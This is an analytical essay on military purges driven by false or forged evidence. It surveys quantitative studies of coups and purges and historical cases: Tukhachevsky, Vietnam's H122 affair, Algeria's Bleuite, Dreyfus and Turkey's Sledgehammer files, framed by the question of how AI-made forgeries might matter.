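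Goldring and Matthews's 2023 study covers 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all in regimes that began with a coup. Rulers purged 31 of these members. Among those from the military and security services, rulers purged 17 percent of the members who had played a leading part in the coup, but only 3.5 percent of the rest. They purged 14 percent of the civilians who had not led the coup. Only nine civilians had led it, too few to say much about. The researchers argue that these rulers need military men to help them govern and to protect them from popular revolt and foreign attack, but distrust anyone who has already helped to overthrow a government.

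The study opens with a case close to the subject of forged evidence. General Hardan al-Tikriti helped lead Iraq's 1968 coup and became defence minister. Saddam Hussein, then a rival in the ruling council, convinced President al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting another coup. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti, who went into exile and was assassinated in Kuwait a year later. The account mentions no forged document, and Saddam may not have needed one. Al-Bakr already had reason to fear a man who had helped lead one coup and commanded the armed forces, and he soon sent another of the coup's leaders abroad as an ambassador.

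The case suggests that rulers most readily believe accusations against people they already fear. Those people are often at risk anyway, so forged evidence may only hasten their removal. It would make more difference to the officers whom rulers usually keep, such as the group with the 3.5 percent rate, but it would succeed only if the suspicion it raised outweighed the ruler's need for their help.

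### Do purges protect rulers or provoke coups?

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, studied leaders who had survived a coup attempt. Authoritarian leaders stayed in power longer when the purge that followed was more severe. Purges did not lengthen the tenure of democratic leaders, and changes in military spending did not lengthen the tenure of either group. The severity of the purge may not fully explain why some authoritarian leaders lasted longer, because those strong enough to carry out a harsh purge might have outlasted weaker leaders even without one.

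Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that purges were associated with a higher risk of coups. Their data cover 114 autocracies and 134 successful coups from 1950 to 2004. They argue that insiders who see the ruler's violence as unfair or unpredictable may strike first. Elected legislatures seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because they give elites somewhere to bargain. The risk of a coup was almost seven times higher in autocracies without one.

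The estimated effect of purges is much smaller. One more purge would raise a country's chance of a coup in a given year from 4 percent, which is about the average in these data, to about 5 percent. In four of the five main versions of the analysis, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The effect is larger and clearer in the fifth version, which covers only half as many country-years.

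The main analysis compares purges and coups in the same year, so a new ruler who seized power in March and jailed the old generals in April could help produce the same pattern. When Bove and Rivera used purges from the previous year instead, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. When they used purges from two or three years earlier, the results were again significant at the 10 percent level. They also tested for the reverse relationship and found no significant effect of coups on purges.

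Bove and Rivera's measure of purges is also rough. It counts only jailings and executions, and it includes opponents outside the regime, so a year in which a government jailed many opposition politicians could look like an army purge. Bove and Rivera used the measure because they knew of no other for repression against insiders.

The two sets of results can be reconciled if a purge is safe at some times and dangerous at others. The leaders Easton and Siverson studied had all just survived a coup attempt, when Sudduth would expect their opponents to be weak. Bove and Rivera's estimate averages across all years, including those when opponents were strong. Bove and Rivera's measure also leaves out dismissals and demotions, which give other officers less reason to fear for their lives.

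If rulers generally wait for a safe moment, the average purge will look safer than one carried out at a random time, and Bove and Rivera's estimate may understate the danger of a badly timed purge. This explanation fits the findings, but none of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would compare similar purges of strong and weak officers and record whether each purge came before or after any coup in the same year.

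### What purges cost an army

Most research on military performance is about coup-proofing in general rather than purges. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth 2016) summarizes this research as showing that coup-proofing usually makes armies less effective and leads to worse results in wars between states. It cites work by Pilster and Böhmelt, whose measure of coup-proofing reflects how a country divides its ground forces among separate organizations, such as the second armies Quinlivan described. Jonathan Powell later applied the measure to sub-Saharan Africa and found that having more separate ground forces was associated with a lower risk of coups but a higher risk of civil war.

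These findings apply only partly to purges, because rival armies may weaken a country for as long as they exist, while a single purge might do only temporary harm. Frequent purges are more comparable to rival armies. *Purging Militaries* cites several studies, including Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge's study of defeat in war, for the view that repeated purges stop officers from developing leadership skills and close ties with their troops.

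Sudduth also offers indirect evidence. In countries where a ruler had removed more than 100 officers at once in the previous five years, government forces killed fewer civilians. Smaller purges, violent purges and purges of top commanders had no clear effect. Sudduth concludes that large purges reduce a regime's ability and willingness to use violence against civilians. Because there are few top posts, most victims of a large purge are middle- and lower-ranking officers, and the army's capacity to act may depend more on them than on its best-known generals.

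That is very different from measuring performance in battle. The officers who remained may have refused to kill civilians rather than lost the ability to do so. The data also include only 126 country-years in which governments killed enough civilians to count, compared with more than 3,000 in which they did not. Still, the result suggests that forged correspondence implicating dozens of majors and colonels could damage an army more than a forged recording that ruined one general.

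Not every purge seems to weaken a state. Braithwaite and Sudduth studied autocracies with a past civil conflict, covering 1,024 country-years between 1969 and 2003. Purges in general had no clear effect on whether fighting broke out again, but after a purge of top officers, the risk of renewed conflict in the following year was 75 percent lower. In Angola, one of their examples, President dos Santos dismissed several top commanders shortly after the civil war ended in 2002, and the former rebels did not take up arms again.

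Braithwaite and Sudduth believe that purging top commanders shows rebels how secure the ruler is. But perhaps only secure rulers dare to dismiss their top commanders, in which case the purge would indicate the ruler's strength but not increase it.

Their explanation depends on the ruler having good information. They argue that the ruler saw during the war which officers were loyal and which were capable, and so could choose whom to remove without weakening the army. Forged evidence undermines that assumption. Removing a famous general might still impress rebels, but if he was loyal and capable, the army would be weaker than it looked.

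War makes the problem worse, because a ruler at war has more reason to suspect a commander of plotting and also needs that commander's skill more. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) reports that coup attempts are about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime.

### What the findings imply about forged evidence

None of these datasets, including those used by Bove and Rivera and by Goldring and Matthews, records whether the evidence against an officer was genuine. The codebook for Sudduth's military data puts officers who "reportedly planned" a coup or assassination in the same category as officers whom a leader dismissed out of fear of a coup, so a real plotter and the victim of a forged letter would receive the same code. For the 2016 study, Sudduth checked that accounts of a purge rested on more than the government's word, but did so to establish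 the ruler's motive rather than the officer's guilt.

So the statistics can't show how many purges began with false evidence or whether those purges ended differently. If a ruler had already decided to remove one top commander, a forgery might persuade him to remove a loyal general instead of a disloyal one. The army would be worse off and the ruler less safe, but the dataset would still show one purge of one top officer. The data also stop before AI made forgery easy. Sudduth's data end in 2005, and none of the other datasets goes past 2020.

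The studies offer indirect evidence about how much a forgery could change. If Sudduth is right that opportunity drives purges, many rulers already want to remove powerful officers and are waiting until it is safe. A forged accusation would then add little to the number of purges, but it could easily affect who is purged. A rival who knew a purge was coming would have a strong reason to supply forged evidence against someone else.

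This reasoning is weakest for the most powerful dictators. A ruler whose officers can never threaten him doesn't need to wait for an opportunity, so his suspicions may determine both whom he purges and when. About half of the leaders in Sudduth's data who purged their militaries more than seven times ran personalist regimes. Convincing forgeries could therefore increase purges in those regimes even if they had little effect on the average autocracy.

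A forgery could also mislead a ruler about whether it was safe to move against a general. Sudduth's model assumes that the ruler and the officers both know how likely a coup is to succeed. Forged messages in which a general's allies appear to abandon him might persuade the ruler that the general was weak, and the ruler might then move against him while he could still fight back.

Forged proof of an imminent coup could have the same result, because the ruler would feel pressure to act at once, however strong the officers were. Purges that started this way might be rare, but they would resemble Obote's move against Amin more than the carefully timed purges that make up much of the statistical record. A ruler who followed Sudduth's logic would instead wait for a strong general to become weaker before removing him, which would also allow more time for someone to discover the forgery.

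## Archives and memoirs: purges in the Soviet, Vietnamese and Algerian armies

Datasets on purges do not record whether the evidence against an officer was genuine, but historians who study a single purge can sometimes find out. Three armies are reputed to have purged their own ranks because of false evidence: the Red Army in 1937–38, the Vietnamese army that was fighting France in 1948, and Algeria's National Liberation Army from 1957. The usual account is that an enemy intelligence service planted the evidence. That account is much better supported in some cases than in others, and it is weakest for the Red Army, the most famous of the three.

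### The Tukhachevsky dossier

On 11 June 1937 a closed military court in Moscow condemned eight senior officers to death. The best known was Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's leading strategist. They were charged with belonging to a "military-fascist plot", backed by Nazi Germany, to overthrow the Soviet government. No such plot existed, and the political police, the NKVD, had built the case from forced confessions. A Soviet court cleared the leading officers in 1957.

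Many books add a forged dossier to this story. Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, describes several versions. In one, Reinhard Heydrich, a German intelligence chief, worked with Nikolai Skoblin, a Russian émigré and Soviet double agent, to forge papers showing that Tukhachevsky was planning a coup with German help. Czechoslovakia's president, Edvard Beneš, believed the information and passed it to the Soviet ambassador in Prague, who reported it to Stalin. In a more common version, Stalin ordered the forgery because he wanted a pretext. Other versions involve only spoken disinformation, with no dossier.

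If the German version were true, it would be the best precedent for the fear of AI forgery, because a foreign power would have destroyed an enemy's high command using only forged documents and a go-between.

Whitewood rejects every version of the dossier story. It comes from memoirs that historians have since discredited, including those of the NKVD defectors Walter Krivitsky and Alexander Orlov and the German intelligence officer Walter Schellenberg. Beneš wrote in his own memoirs that he had heard of the plot from Count Trauttmansdorff, one of Hitler's officials, who had supposedly let slip that Hitler and Tukhachevsky were negotiating in secret. Winston Churchill repeated Beneš's account in his history of the Second World War, but the historian Igor Lukes later showed that it was false. In the early 1960s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev endorsed the dossier story, which suited him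 because it blamed Stalin's suspicious character and German intrigue rather than the Soviet system.

Nobody has found a document that supports the dossier story since the archives opened in the early 1990s. Stalin met the army's senior officers from 1 to 4 June 1937 to discuss the plot, and the transcript of all four days contains no mention of a dossier. The prosecution did not use one at the trial. Some of the officers at the June meeting seem to have been truly shocked to hear that their colleagues were traitors, and they disagreed over the details. A file of incriminating German papers would have been an obvious thing to show them.

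This silence nearly rules out the idea that Stalin ordered the forgery, since there is little point in forging evidence to make an execution look justified and then hiding it. It is weaker evidence against the German version, because Stalin might have believed a secret file and kept quiet to protect the source, and important Soviet documents are still classified. But the only people who vouch for such a file are unreliable, and the surviving evidence explains the arrests without it.

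In *The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38* (Whitewood 2015), Whitewood does allow for a smaller German role, calling it entirely possible that Germany was spreading rumours about disloyal Soviet generals. Many such rumours were circulating. In January 1937 the Berlin correspondent of *Pravda*, the party newspaper, wrote to his editor about a secret connection between the Nazis and the Red Army's leaders, including Tukhachevsky. In March, according to the NKVD, the French war minister, Édouard Daladier, told the Soviet ambassador about a possible German-sponsored coup involving Soviet commanders. Whether Germany started any of these rumours is unknown.

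### Rumours of Soviet manufacture

Some of the rumors about Tukhachevsky were much older, and the Soviet police had started them. Whitewood (2015), in *Subversion in the Red Army and the Military Purge of 1937-38*, traces them to deception operations of the 1920s against the Whites, who had lost the Russian civil war and gone into exile. In one operation, the Trust, the police spread word that Tukhachevsky and other prominent officers belonged to a secret White organization, and they succeeded in using this story to lure real conspirators into the open.

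It also filled White newspapers, diaries and intelligence reports with talk of a "Russian Bonaparte" in the Red Army. Some exiles believed the talk and acted on it. In March 1924 the police reported that a White officer planned to offer Tukhachevsky a role in a military coup. The false story of his disloyalty had prompted a real approach, which could then go into his file as a reason for concern. Similar rumours returned in the 1930s, with Germany in place of the Whites.

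Even so, accusations against the army failed twice before 1937. In November 1927 Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, who headed the political police, reported that supporters of Leon Trotsky had planned to seize the Kremlin and police headquarters. He warned that the army was already "partly contaminated" and its commanders often unreliable. Stalin praised the police for foiling the coup but wrote that he could not "fully share" their pessimism about the army, and he ordered no crackdown on it. Menzhinsky himself was unconvinced when a prisoner in another case that year claimed links to soldiers who were planning a coup, and he asked for a more detailed report.

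The 1930 accusation was far more dangerous, because it named Tukhachevsky. The police were arresting former tsarist officers in an operation called *vesna* ("spring"), and two of those arrested, who taught at a military academy, said under interrogation that he led a conspiracy. Stalin took the claim seriously, writing to his ally Sergo Ordzhonikidze, "Is it possible? Of course, it is possible." But he waited some weeks and then, with Ordzhonikidze and the army's chief, Kliment Voroshilov, brought Tukhachevsky face to face with the two accusers. Afterwards he told Molotov that Tukhachevsky had turned out to be "100% clean".

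By the usual estimate, about 3,000 former tsarist officers lost their posts in the operation, though one historian thinks the number may have been as high as 10,000. Most of the officers the police arrested taught in the academies, and the regime had never much trusted men of their class. Whitewood remarks that police files of this kind "only ever got thicker", and he thinks the suspicion of Tukhachevsky never quite went away.

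In 1930 the political police presented Stalin with false testimony that Tukhachevsky led a conspiracy, and Stalin cleared him. When they presented much the same testimony in 1937, Stalin had him shot, so better forgery can't explain the different outcome.

### From suspicion to arrest in 1937

The circumstances surrounding the accusation had changed. Hitler had come to power in 1933 and ended the arrangement under which German and Soviet officers trained together. Nearly all of the Red Army's leaders had spent time in Germany under that arrangement, which now looked suspicious. In August 1936 a show trial tied Stalin's former political opponents to the Nazis, and the police began arresting officers who had once supported Trotsky. In November Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism.

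Arrests in the military were still few at the end of 1936. Between August and December the police arrested 212 people there as Trotskyist counter-revolutionaries, and only 32 of them were officers. At a party meeting in early 1937, Voroshilov said that fortunately not many enemies had been found in the army. Molotov answered that it would be ridiculous to imagine wreckers in every part of the economy and none in the military. Two weeks later Voroshilov told military party members that the army must be "utterly and completely clean".

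The first testimony against the high command came in late April, when Nikolai Ezhov, the new head of the NKVD, was purging his predecessor's allies in the police. Under interrogation, three of them linked Tukhachevsky and others to a planned palace coup. One had run the department that guarded the army against subversion, so he knew from years of looking for plots what one was supposed to look like. Between 8 and 10 May, an arrested brigade commander named Medvedev supplied more names.

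On 10 May Voroshilov sent Stalin and Molotov a long report saying that Japanese, German and Trotskyist agents had penetrated the army and done "considerable damage". He called for checks on every officer and a search for sabotage behind every accident. On the same day the Politburo moved Tukhachevsky from his post as Voroshilov's deputy to a provincial command. Whitewood argues that the report probably gave Stalin the final push.

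The chronology is slightly awkward for that argument because Voroshilov requested the transfer in a letter of 9 May, the day before he sent the report. Whitewood acknowledges that Stalin may have been behind the request and suggests that he already knew what the report would contain. Voroshilov's motives are also uncertain. He may have believed the spies were real, or he may have needed to explain how his own deputy could have been a spy without his noticing.

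The police arrested two of the accused generals on 14 and 15 May, and one of them, Boris Feldman, agreed on 19 May to testify to a plot led by Tukhachevsky. They arrested Tukhachevsky on 22 May, and he had confessed by the end of the month. Bloodstains on the transcripts of his interrogation suggest that he was tortured. Vitaly Primakov, one of the former Trotskyists, had denied everything for nine months before he gave in.

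Whitewood believes that Stalin wanted to verify the case personally, as he had in 1930. He saw Ezhov regularly in late May, and a letter from Primakov indicates that Stalin had taken part in Primakov's interrogation. But by this stage verification largely meant the same interrogators obtaining more confessions. At least one prisoner, the divisional commander Dmitry Shmidt, tried to warn Stalin, writing to him from prison on 6 April to withdraw his confessions. Ellis's *Whitewashing the Great Terror* quotes the letter, in which Shmidt called the accusations fantasy and his testimony "a lie, 100%". The case kept growing for two more months. The models did not specify how Stalin reacted on learning that a piece of evidence was false. If Shmidt's letter reached him, it seems to have made no difference, whereas in 1930 he had heard the accused man out.

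### The purge spreads

In the nine days after the trial, the NKVD arrested 980 senior officers as members of the plot. Ordinary soldiers and officers joined in, and by August the army's political administration had received more than ten thousand letters about the conspiracy. The historian Roger Reese, whose work Whitewood discusses, attributes their participation to the routine purges of the 1920s and early 1930s, when the ranks had learned to look for class enemies everywhere.

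By the time the purge stopped in November 1938, the army had discharged about 35,000 of its leaders, and the police had arrested nearly 10,000. The army eventually reinstated more than 11,000 of those it had discharged, almost a third, but others had died, and the reinstatements did not restore units to what they had been. The purge removed 3 of 5 marshals, 13 of 15 army commanders, 50 of 57 corps commanders and 154 of 186 divisional commanders, according to figures from the historian Robert Conquest that Ellis repeats.

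The effects were plain within months. In November 1937 the commander of the Transcaucasian district, N. V. Kuibyshev, told Voroshilov that a captain was now leading the district's Armenian division because "we could not find anyone better". The Azerbaijani division's commander was a major who had taught in an academy for the past six years and had never commanded even a battalion. The district lacked a quarter of its commanders, and its specialist units lacked 40 to 50 percent of theirs. Kuibyshev blamed the "bloodletting", and his audience laughed.

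### Did Stalin believe in the plot?

Whitewood argues that Stalin believed in the plot, or at least believed in it enough to think inaction too risky with a war approaching. Many historians disagree. In Conquest's account, which dominated for decades, Stalin was extending his personal control over the last institution that might have resisted him. Iuliia Kantor and Nikolai Cherushev, who worked in the opened archives, take broadly the same view. Sergei Minakov thinks there was a real but limited intrigue among several generals who wanted Voroshilov removed. Whitewood replies that the evidence for it is circumstantial, and that the generals' dislike of Voroshilov doesn't show they were plotting to remove him.

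Ellis, in a polemical essay, defends Conquest and insists that Stalin knew the officers were innocent. The two sides often read the same facts in opposite ways. The delay between Tukhachevsky's demotion and his arrest, for example, is consistent with both views. Whitewood sees it as hesitation, and the historian Gábor Rittersporn likewise thought it "hardly the usual treatment of dangerous conspirators". Ellis sees it as a familiar technique for breaking a victim's nerve, and counts Stalin's earlier favours to Tukhachevsky as part of that technique.

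Ellis also points out that on 10 June, the day before the trial, the editor of *Pravda* sent Stalin an article that declared the men guilty. This shows that the trial was a sham, but not that Stalin thought the men innocent, since he could have scripted the verdict even if he was sure of their guilt.

Ellis argues more convincingly that large foreign networks inside the army would have needed radios, codes, weapons and couriers, yet the NKVD had found none in years of searching. Anyone who wanted to test the story could have asked to see some. Ellis adds that Stalin did not simply accept what the NKVD told him, since he dismissed accurate warnings of a German attack in 1940–41, some of which came from the NKVD. That is true, but it may only show that he believed what he already feared and disbelieved what was inconvenient.

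Whitewood's account fits the wider terror less well, because a fear of German spies in the army does little to explain why the purges of 1937–38 reached every Soviet institution and even some 27 astronomers. Whitewood replies that the army purge came first. The first mass operation against ordinary citizens began on 30 July 1937, weeks after the generals' trial, and he suggests that the supposed discovery of traitors at the top of the army set it off. He admits that the documents that could settle the question are still closed.

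Neither side gives much weight to forgery by a foreign enemy. If Ellis is right, the evidence was a pretext for a decision Stalin had already made. If Whitewood is right, false evidence helped persuade Stalin, but Soviet interrogators produced it by beating prisoners, and Soviet officials then repeated it in reports to one another. Whitewood's account fits Stalin's actions in 1927 and 1930 somewhat better, because if Stalin had only wanted a pretext, he could have used the one he had in 1930. This does not show that he acted in 1937 only because he believed the evidence.

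### Vietnam and the agent called H122

The Vietnamese case did start with a document. In March 1948, during the war with France, the military intelligence service of the communist-led Democratic Republic of Vietnam obtained an enemy paper headed "Report by the Agent Code-name H122". According to *H122 Affair*, an entry in a historical dictionary from the University of Quebec in Montreal (UQAM), the paper dealt with the republic's plans for its next offensive. It seemed that only someone in the high command of the Viet Bac, the northern region where the army had its main bases, could have written it.

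In a fast hunt for the spy, intelligence officers and police interrogated some 200 cadres and soldiers and 103 civilians, using torture freely. Many prisoners admitted to working for the Deuxième Bureau, French military intelligence, or to belonging to anti-communist nationalist parties. Guillemot (2013), in *De l'invention et de l'usage de « l'ennemi intérieur »*, dates the affair to the autumn of 1948 rather than the spring. He describes more than a month of arrests across five regiments, with suspicion reaching regimental commanders and the regional staff.

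The prisoners' answers matched suspicions that were older than the document. Vietnamese communists had treated the Nationalist Party, or Quoc Dan Dang, as a deadly rival since the late 1920s. They had fought it in the colonial prisons, and in 1946 their police had set out to destroy it. In May 1948 a police conference discussed how to guard against spies and "internal enemies". The danger was partly real, since French services were sending agents into communist areas. Interrogators therefore already had a particular kind of traitor in mind, and prisoners who wanted the pain to stop could guess what kind.

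Ho Chi Minh and the party's Central Committee then called in Tran Dang Ninh, the head of its control commission. Ninh stopped the arrests and limited the use of torture. He went through the hundreds of files, interviewed scores of prisoners and compared their confessions, which were strangely alike, according to Guillemot. Each suspect had confessed to being both a French spy and a member of the Nationalist Party, and most had said that the Nationalist network reached every level of the army.

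If the same interrogators had put the same expectations to every prisoner, two hundred matching confessions were little better evidence than one, though the interrogators must have seen the agreement as corroboration. Ninh had the inquiry redone from the beginning and found that many suspects had talked under torture. He concluded that H122 had never existed and that the Nationalist Party had not infiltrated the army.

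He also concluded that the French had planted the report to cause this kind of panic. Guillemot accepts this conclusion and calls the affair a lesson in psychological warfare. A Vietnamese official who had been there told the historian Georges Boudarel that his side had "easily believed" the deception. But UQAM notes that no French source has confirmed that any such operation took place.

The evidence that the confessions were false is stronger than the evidence that the French forged the report. Ninh could show from the files that the confessions were worthless, but he had no comparable way to tell who had written the report. A French officer might have forged it, or a dishonest informer might have invented a well-placed source to please the French who paid him, in which case they were fooled too. If the military plans in the report were accurate, they had leaked from somewhere, whatever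 the truth about H122. The party also had a motive to blame French cunning, because it had just tortured its own soldiers.

Ninh's inquiry saved many of the accused, but the idea behind the accusations survived. In the 1950s, as the party purged its cells during land reform, it adopted a "percentage method" from its Chinese advisers, which assumed that 5 percent of the Nationalist Party's members had slipped into communist organizations to sabotage them. Boudarel thought the figure might have made some sense in China, where the Nationalists had ruled for years, but none in Vietnam. By then, accusers no longer needed a captured document. Local reports of infiltrators followed, and according to one, the Nationalist Party controlled eight communist party cells in a single province.

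### Algeria and the Bleuite

The Algerian case is the only one of the three in which an enemy officer described the deception as his own work. In 1957, while French paratroopers were breaking up the rebel network in Algiers, Captain Paul-Alain Léger persuaded captured militants to change sides. They walked the old city in workmen's blue overalls, which gave the purge that followed its name, the *Bleuite*, roughly "the blue sickness".

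Léger used these men to infiltrate what was left of the network, and then turned to the guerrillas of Wilaya III, the National Liberation Army's regional command in Kabylia, the mountainous region east of the capital. Colonel Amirouche Aït Hamouda commanded them. According to Léger, he let a young woman in his custody glimpse papers suggesting that some of Amirouche's officers were being paid by the French, and then released her. She joined the guerrillas, who soon interrogated her. Under torture she gave names, the people she named gave others, and in 1958 Amirouche's men executed large numbers of supposed traitors.

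The papers only had to convince one frightened prisoner for a few minutes, and no expert ever examined them. Someone who had no wish to deceive the guerrillas told them about the papers, and the guerrillas then produced further evidence themselves.

Léger's memoirs deserve some of the same caution as the Tukhachevsky memoirs, because an intelligence officer has a strong motive to claim that his trick ruined an enemy force. His account is still much better supported than the dossier story, since nobody disputes that the turned militants existed or that the purge happened. It is uncertain how much of the killing his trick caused.

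In a 1998 study of plots and purges in the Algerian army, the historian Charles-Robert Ageron emphasized the spy mania and sectarianism already strong within the army itself. Considerable evidence supports his view. The National Liberation Front, the army's parent political organization, was fighting a rival independence movement as well as the French. Guerrillas from the villages often distrusted the students and townspeople who had fled to join them, and these recruits were prominent among the victims. Kabylia's fighters also knew from experience that men could serve one side while secretly working for the other. In 1956 the French had secretly armed a force of Kabyles to hunt the rebels, then discovered that many of its men had been working for the rebels all along.

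Events elsewhere also support Ageron. Amirouche wrote to warn other commanders of the plot, and purges, with executions, followed in some of their regions. But Ali Kafi, who commanded neighbouring Wilaya II, was sceptical, and his region seems to have largely escaped. Still, the spy mania had existed for some time before 1958 without killing on this scale, so Léger's deception, which supplied the names of particular suspects, probably helped cause the purges.

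Estimates of the number killed differ by a factor of about ten. Some veterans of Wilaya III put the total in the hundreds. French officers and several historians have put it in the thousands, but the higher totals tend to include purges in other regions. The guerrillas killed in secret, and no reliable list of victims exists.

Politics has also affected the reported death toll. *Amirouche, une vie, deux morts, un testament*, a sympathetic book by the Algerian opposition politician Sadi, describes two campaigns to discredit the colonel. During the war, the French army called him "the bloodthirsty Amirouche" and promised that his death would bring peace closer. After independence, according to Sadi, the security services of Houari Boumediene, the army chief who later became president, portrayed him as a paranoid enemy of intellectuals. A high death toll helped both campaigns, while his admirers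 benefit from a low one. Kafi is not a neutral witness either, since Sadi quotes him as later naming Amirouche among the three dangers to Algeria.

Sadi acknowledges the Bleuite as one of the war's tragedies and mistakes, and argues that many of the movement's conflicts could have ended more peacefully if it had had regular forums for mediation. Wilaya III had none that could overrule its commander. The movement's leaders were mostly abroad, and Amirouche was on bad terms with some of the most powerful. In March 1959, French troops caught and killed him on his way to Tunisia. By Sadi's account, he was going there to demand that Boumediene's army on the border and the movement's secret service be dissolved.

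### How the accusations multiplied, and who could stop them

In all three armies, people in authority already suspected a certain kind of person before the evidence arrived: generals who had trained in Germany in the Soviet case, secret Nationalists in the Vietnamese case, and students from Algiers in the Algerian case. Each suspicion contained some truth, which made it harder to dismiss. The false evidence only had to attach the suspicion to somebody. These cases count against the view that adversaries are held back by the quality of their forgeries. The H122 report in Vietnam was a few claims on paper, Léger's documents in Algeria only had to be convincing at a glance, and the Soviet purge needed no enemy document at all.

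Torture then spread suspicion in a way no forger could have, because every prisoner was a possible source of new suspects. How far it spread depended on the number of arrests that each confession caused. If each confession led to two more arrests, a single arrest would grow to 127 after six rounds of questioning (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64). At an average of one half, the total would reach only about two before the affair died out. Ninh lowered that number by restraining the torturers and stopping the arrests, which he could do before he knew whether H122 was real.

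The same arithmetic suggests that AI would add most to the danger in armies that now contain false accusations fairly well, because it makes forgeries easy to produce in large numbers. In an army where each confession leads to two arrests, one forged report is enough to start a purge, and a forger gains little from making fifty. Where each confession leads to half an arrest on average, the damage rises in proportion to the number of forgeries, so one would produce about two prisoners and fifty about a hundred. The worst purges would still happen in armies where accusations spread on their own.

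Ninh, who stopped the process in Vietnam, came from outside the chain of command that had started it. He had not ordered the arrests, so he had no need to defend them, and he had the backing of Ho Chi Minh, who evidently cared more about keeping the army intact than about finding every traitor. Kafi could protect Wilaya II because he was Amirouche's equal, but nobody inside Wilaya III had that standing.

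In the Soviet Union, only Stalin had the power to clear or condemn an accused commander. He cleared Tukhachevsky in 1930 but had him condemned in 1937. Voroshilov had some ability to shield the army and at first tried to, but he gave up within weeks of Molotov's rebuke. By June he was calling on officers to sweep out the traitors "with an iron broom".

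## Court records: forged files in the Dreyfus and Sledgehammer cases

The H122 report and Captain Léger's papers never reached a court. In the Dreyfus case in France in the 1890s and the Sledgehammer case in Turkey from 2010, defence lawyers and outside experts eventually examined the false evidence against officers, and judges had to give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Judges convicted the officers in both cases, and the officers were not exonerated until years after evidence was found to be false.

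### The Dreyfus affair

In September 1894 French counter-intelligence obtained a note offering military secrets to the German attaché in Paris. The note was genuine. Staff officers decided that the handwriting resembled that of Captain Alfred Dreyfus, one of the few Jewish officers on the General Staff. Alphonse Bertillon, the Paris police's identification expert, explained the differences by arguing that Dreyfus had forged his own handwriting so that he could later claim someone had framed him.

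A closed court martial tried Dreyfus that December. While the judges deliberated, the war ministry gave them a secret file that the defence had never seen. Its best-known item was a letter between foreign attachés about "that scoundrel D.", who was not Dreyfus. The judges convicted Dreyfus unanimously, and the government sent him to Devil's Island, off French Guiana.

In 1896 the new head of counter-intelligence, Georges Picquart, recognized the handwriting on the note as that of another officer, Major Ferdinand Esterhazy. His superiors told him to leave the matter alone and later posted him to Tunisia. In the autumn of 1896 his subordinate, Major Hubert-Joseph Henry, used parts of genuine letters to forge one in which the Italian attaché appeared to name Dreyfus. The war minister, Godefroy Cavaignac, read the forgery to parliament in July 1898 as proof of Dreyfus's guilt. Five weeks later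 a member of Cavaignac's staff, Captain Louis Cuignet, examined the letter by lamplight and saw that the ruled lines on the paper were of two colours. Henry confessed on 30 August and killed himself in his cell the next day.

Even after that, a second court martial convicted Dreyfus in September 1899. The president pardoned him ten days later, but France's highest court did not annul the verdict until July 1906.

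The army defended the forgery partly because any new inquiry threatened the generals who had arranged for the judges to see a secret file, which was illegal. Many officers also sincerely believed Dreyfus was guilty, a belief that antisemitism made easier to hold, and thought Henry had only supplied missing proof of something true. Others thought admitting an error would weaken the army against Germany. About 25,000 people gave money to a fund for Henry's widow after his confession. Picquart went to prison on a charge of forging the evidence against Esterhazy.

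Henry forged his letter two years after Dreyfus was convicted, to protect the conviction. Forged evidence can therefore make a wrongful removal harder to reverse, even when it didn't cause the removal.

### The Sledgehammer files

On 20 January 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* published what it described as a military plan from 2003, code-named Sledgehammer (*Balyoz*), to overthrow the new government of the Justice and Development Party (AKP). The plotters would supposedly bomb two Istanbul mosques, shoot down a Turkish jet and blame Greece, and then take power amid the chaos. The reporter, Mehmet Baransu, said an anonymous source had given him the material. Turkey's Constitutional Court stated in *Sencer Başat and others* (2014) that he later gave prosecutors 19 CDs, 10 audio tapes and 2,229 pages of documents.

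Most of this material was genuine. Genser and Fletcher (2012) note in their *Petition to United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention*, written for the defendants' families, that both sides accepted 16 of the CDs as genuine. Both also accepted the tapes of a seminar that General Çetin Doğan, commander of the First Army, held on 5–7 March 2003. He asked 162 officers how they would respond to an extreme scenario that included an Islamist uprising. Nobody on the tapes mentioned Sledgehammer. The plan appeared only in unsigned computer files on two of the three disputed CDs. One of these two, CD 11, held 282 files. About 130 of them were also on the undisputed CDs, so the false files were mixed with real ones.

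More files turned up after anonymous tips. In December 2010 prosecutors found a hard drive and more CDs in a storage area at the Gölcük naval base, and in April 2011 police reported finding a thumb drive in a retired colonel's home. By the end of 2011 the case had 365 defendants (367 by the Constitutional Court's count). Nearly all were serving or retired officers, but only 52 had attended the seminar.

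### Signs of forgery

The economist Dani Rodrik (2014), in *The Plot Against the Generals*, describes how he and his wife, Pınar Doğan, began finding errors in the files within days of the first story. Rodrik became one of the case's leading critics, but he is also General Doğan's son-in-law, so his account of people's motives calls for caution. The evidence for the errors does not depend on his word, because other people examined the same files.

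Some of the errors were names that did not yet exist on the files' supposed dates. The main plan, dated December 2002, listed a youth union founded in 2006 as a friendly organization. Another file, supposedly last saved in February 2003, named a hospital that only took that name in 2008. Genser and Fletcher also cite a drug company, Yeni Recordati, whose name dates from July 2009. If that date is right, someone was still working on the files about six months before *Taraf* published them. Experts working for the First Army's own prosecutor had found similar problems by June 2010, before the trial began.

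Other files placed officers where they had not been. One naval officer, Barbaros Büyüksağnak, had supposedly attended planning meetings in Ankara, but his passport stamps and border police records showed that he was serving in Rome at the time. The files also gave his full name, Yaşar Barbaros Büyüksağnak, although military records did not use "Yaşar" until 2007. Another officer was at the US Naval War College in Rhode Island on the day he had supposedly written a document in Ankara.

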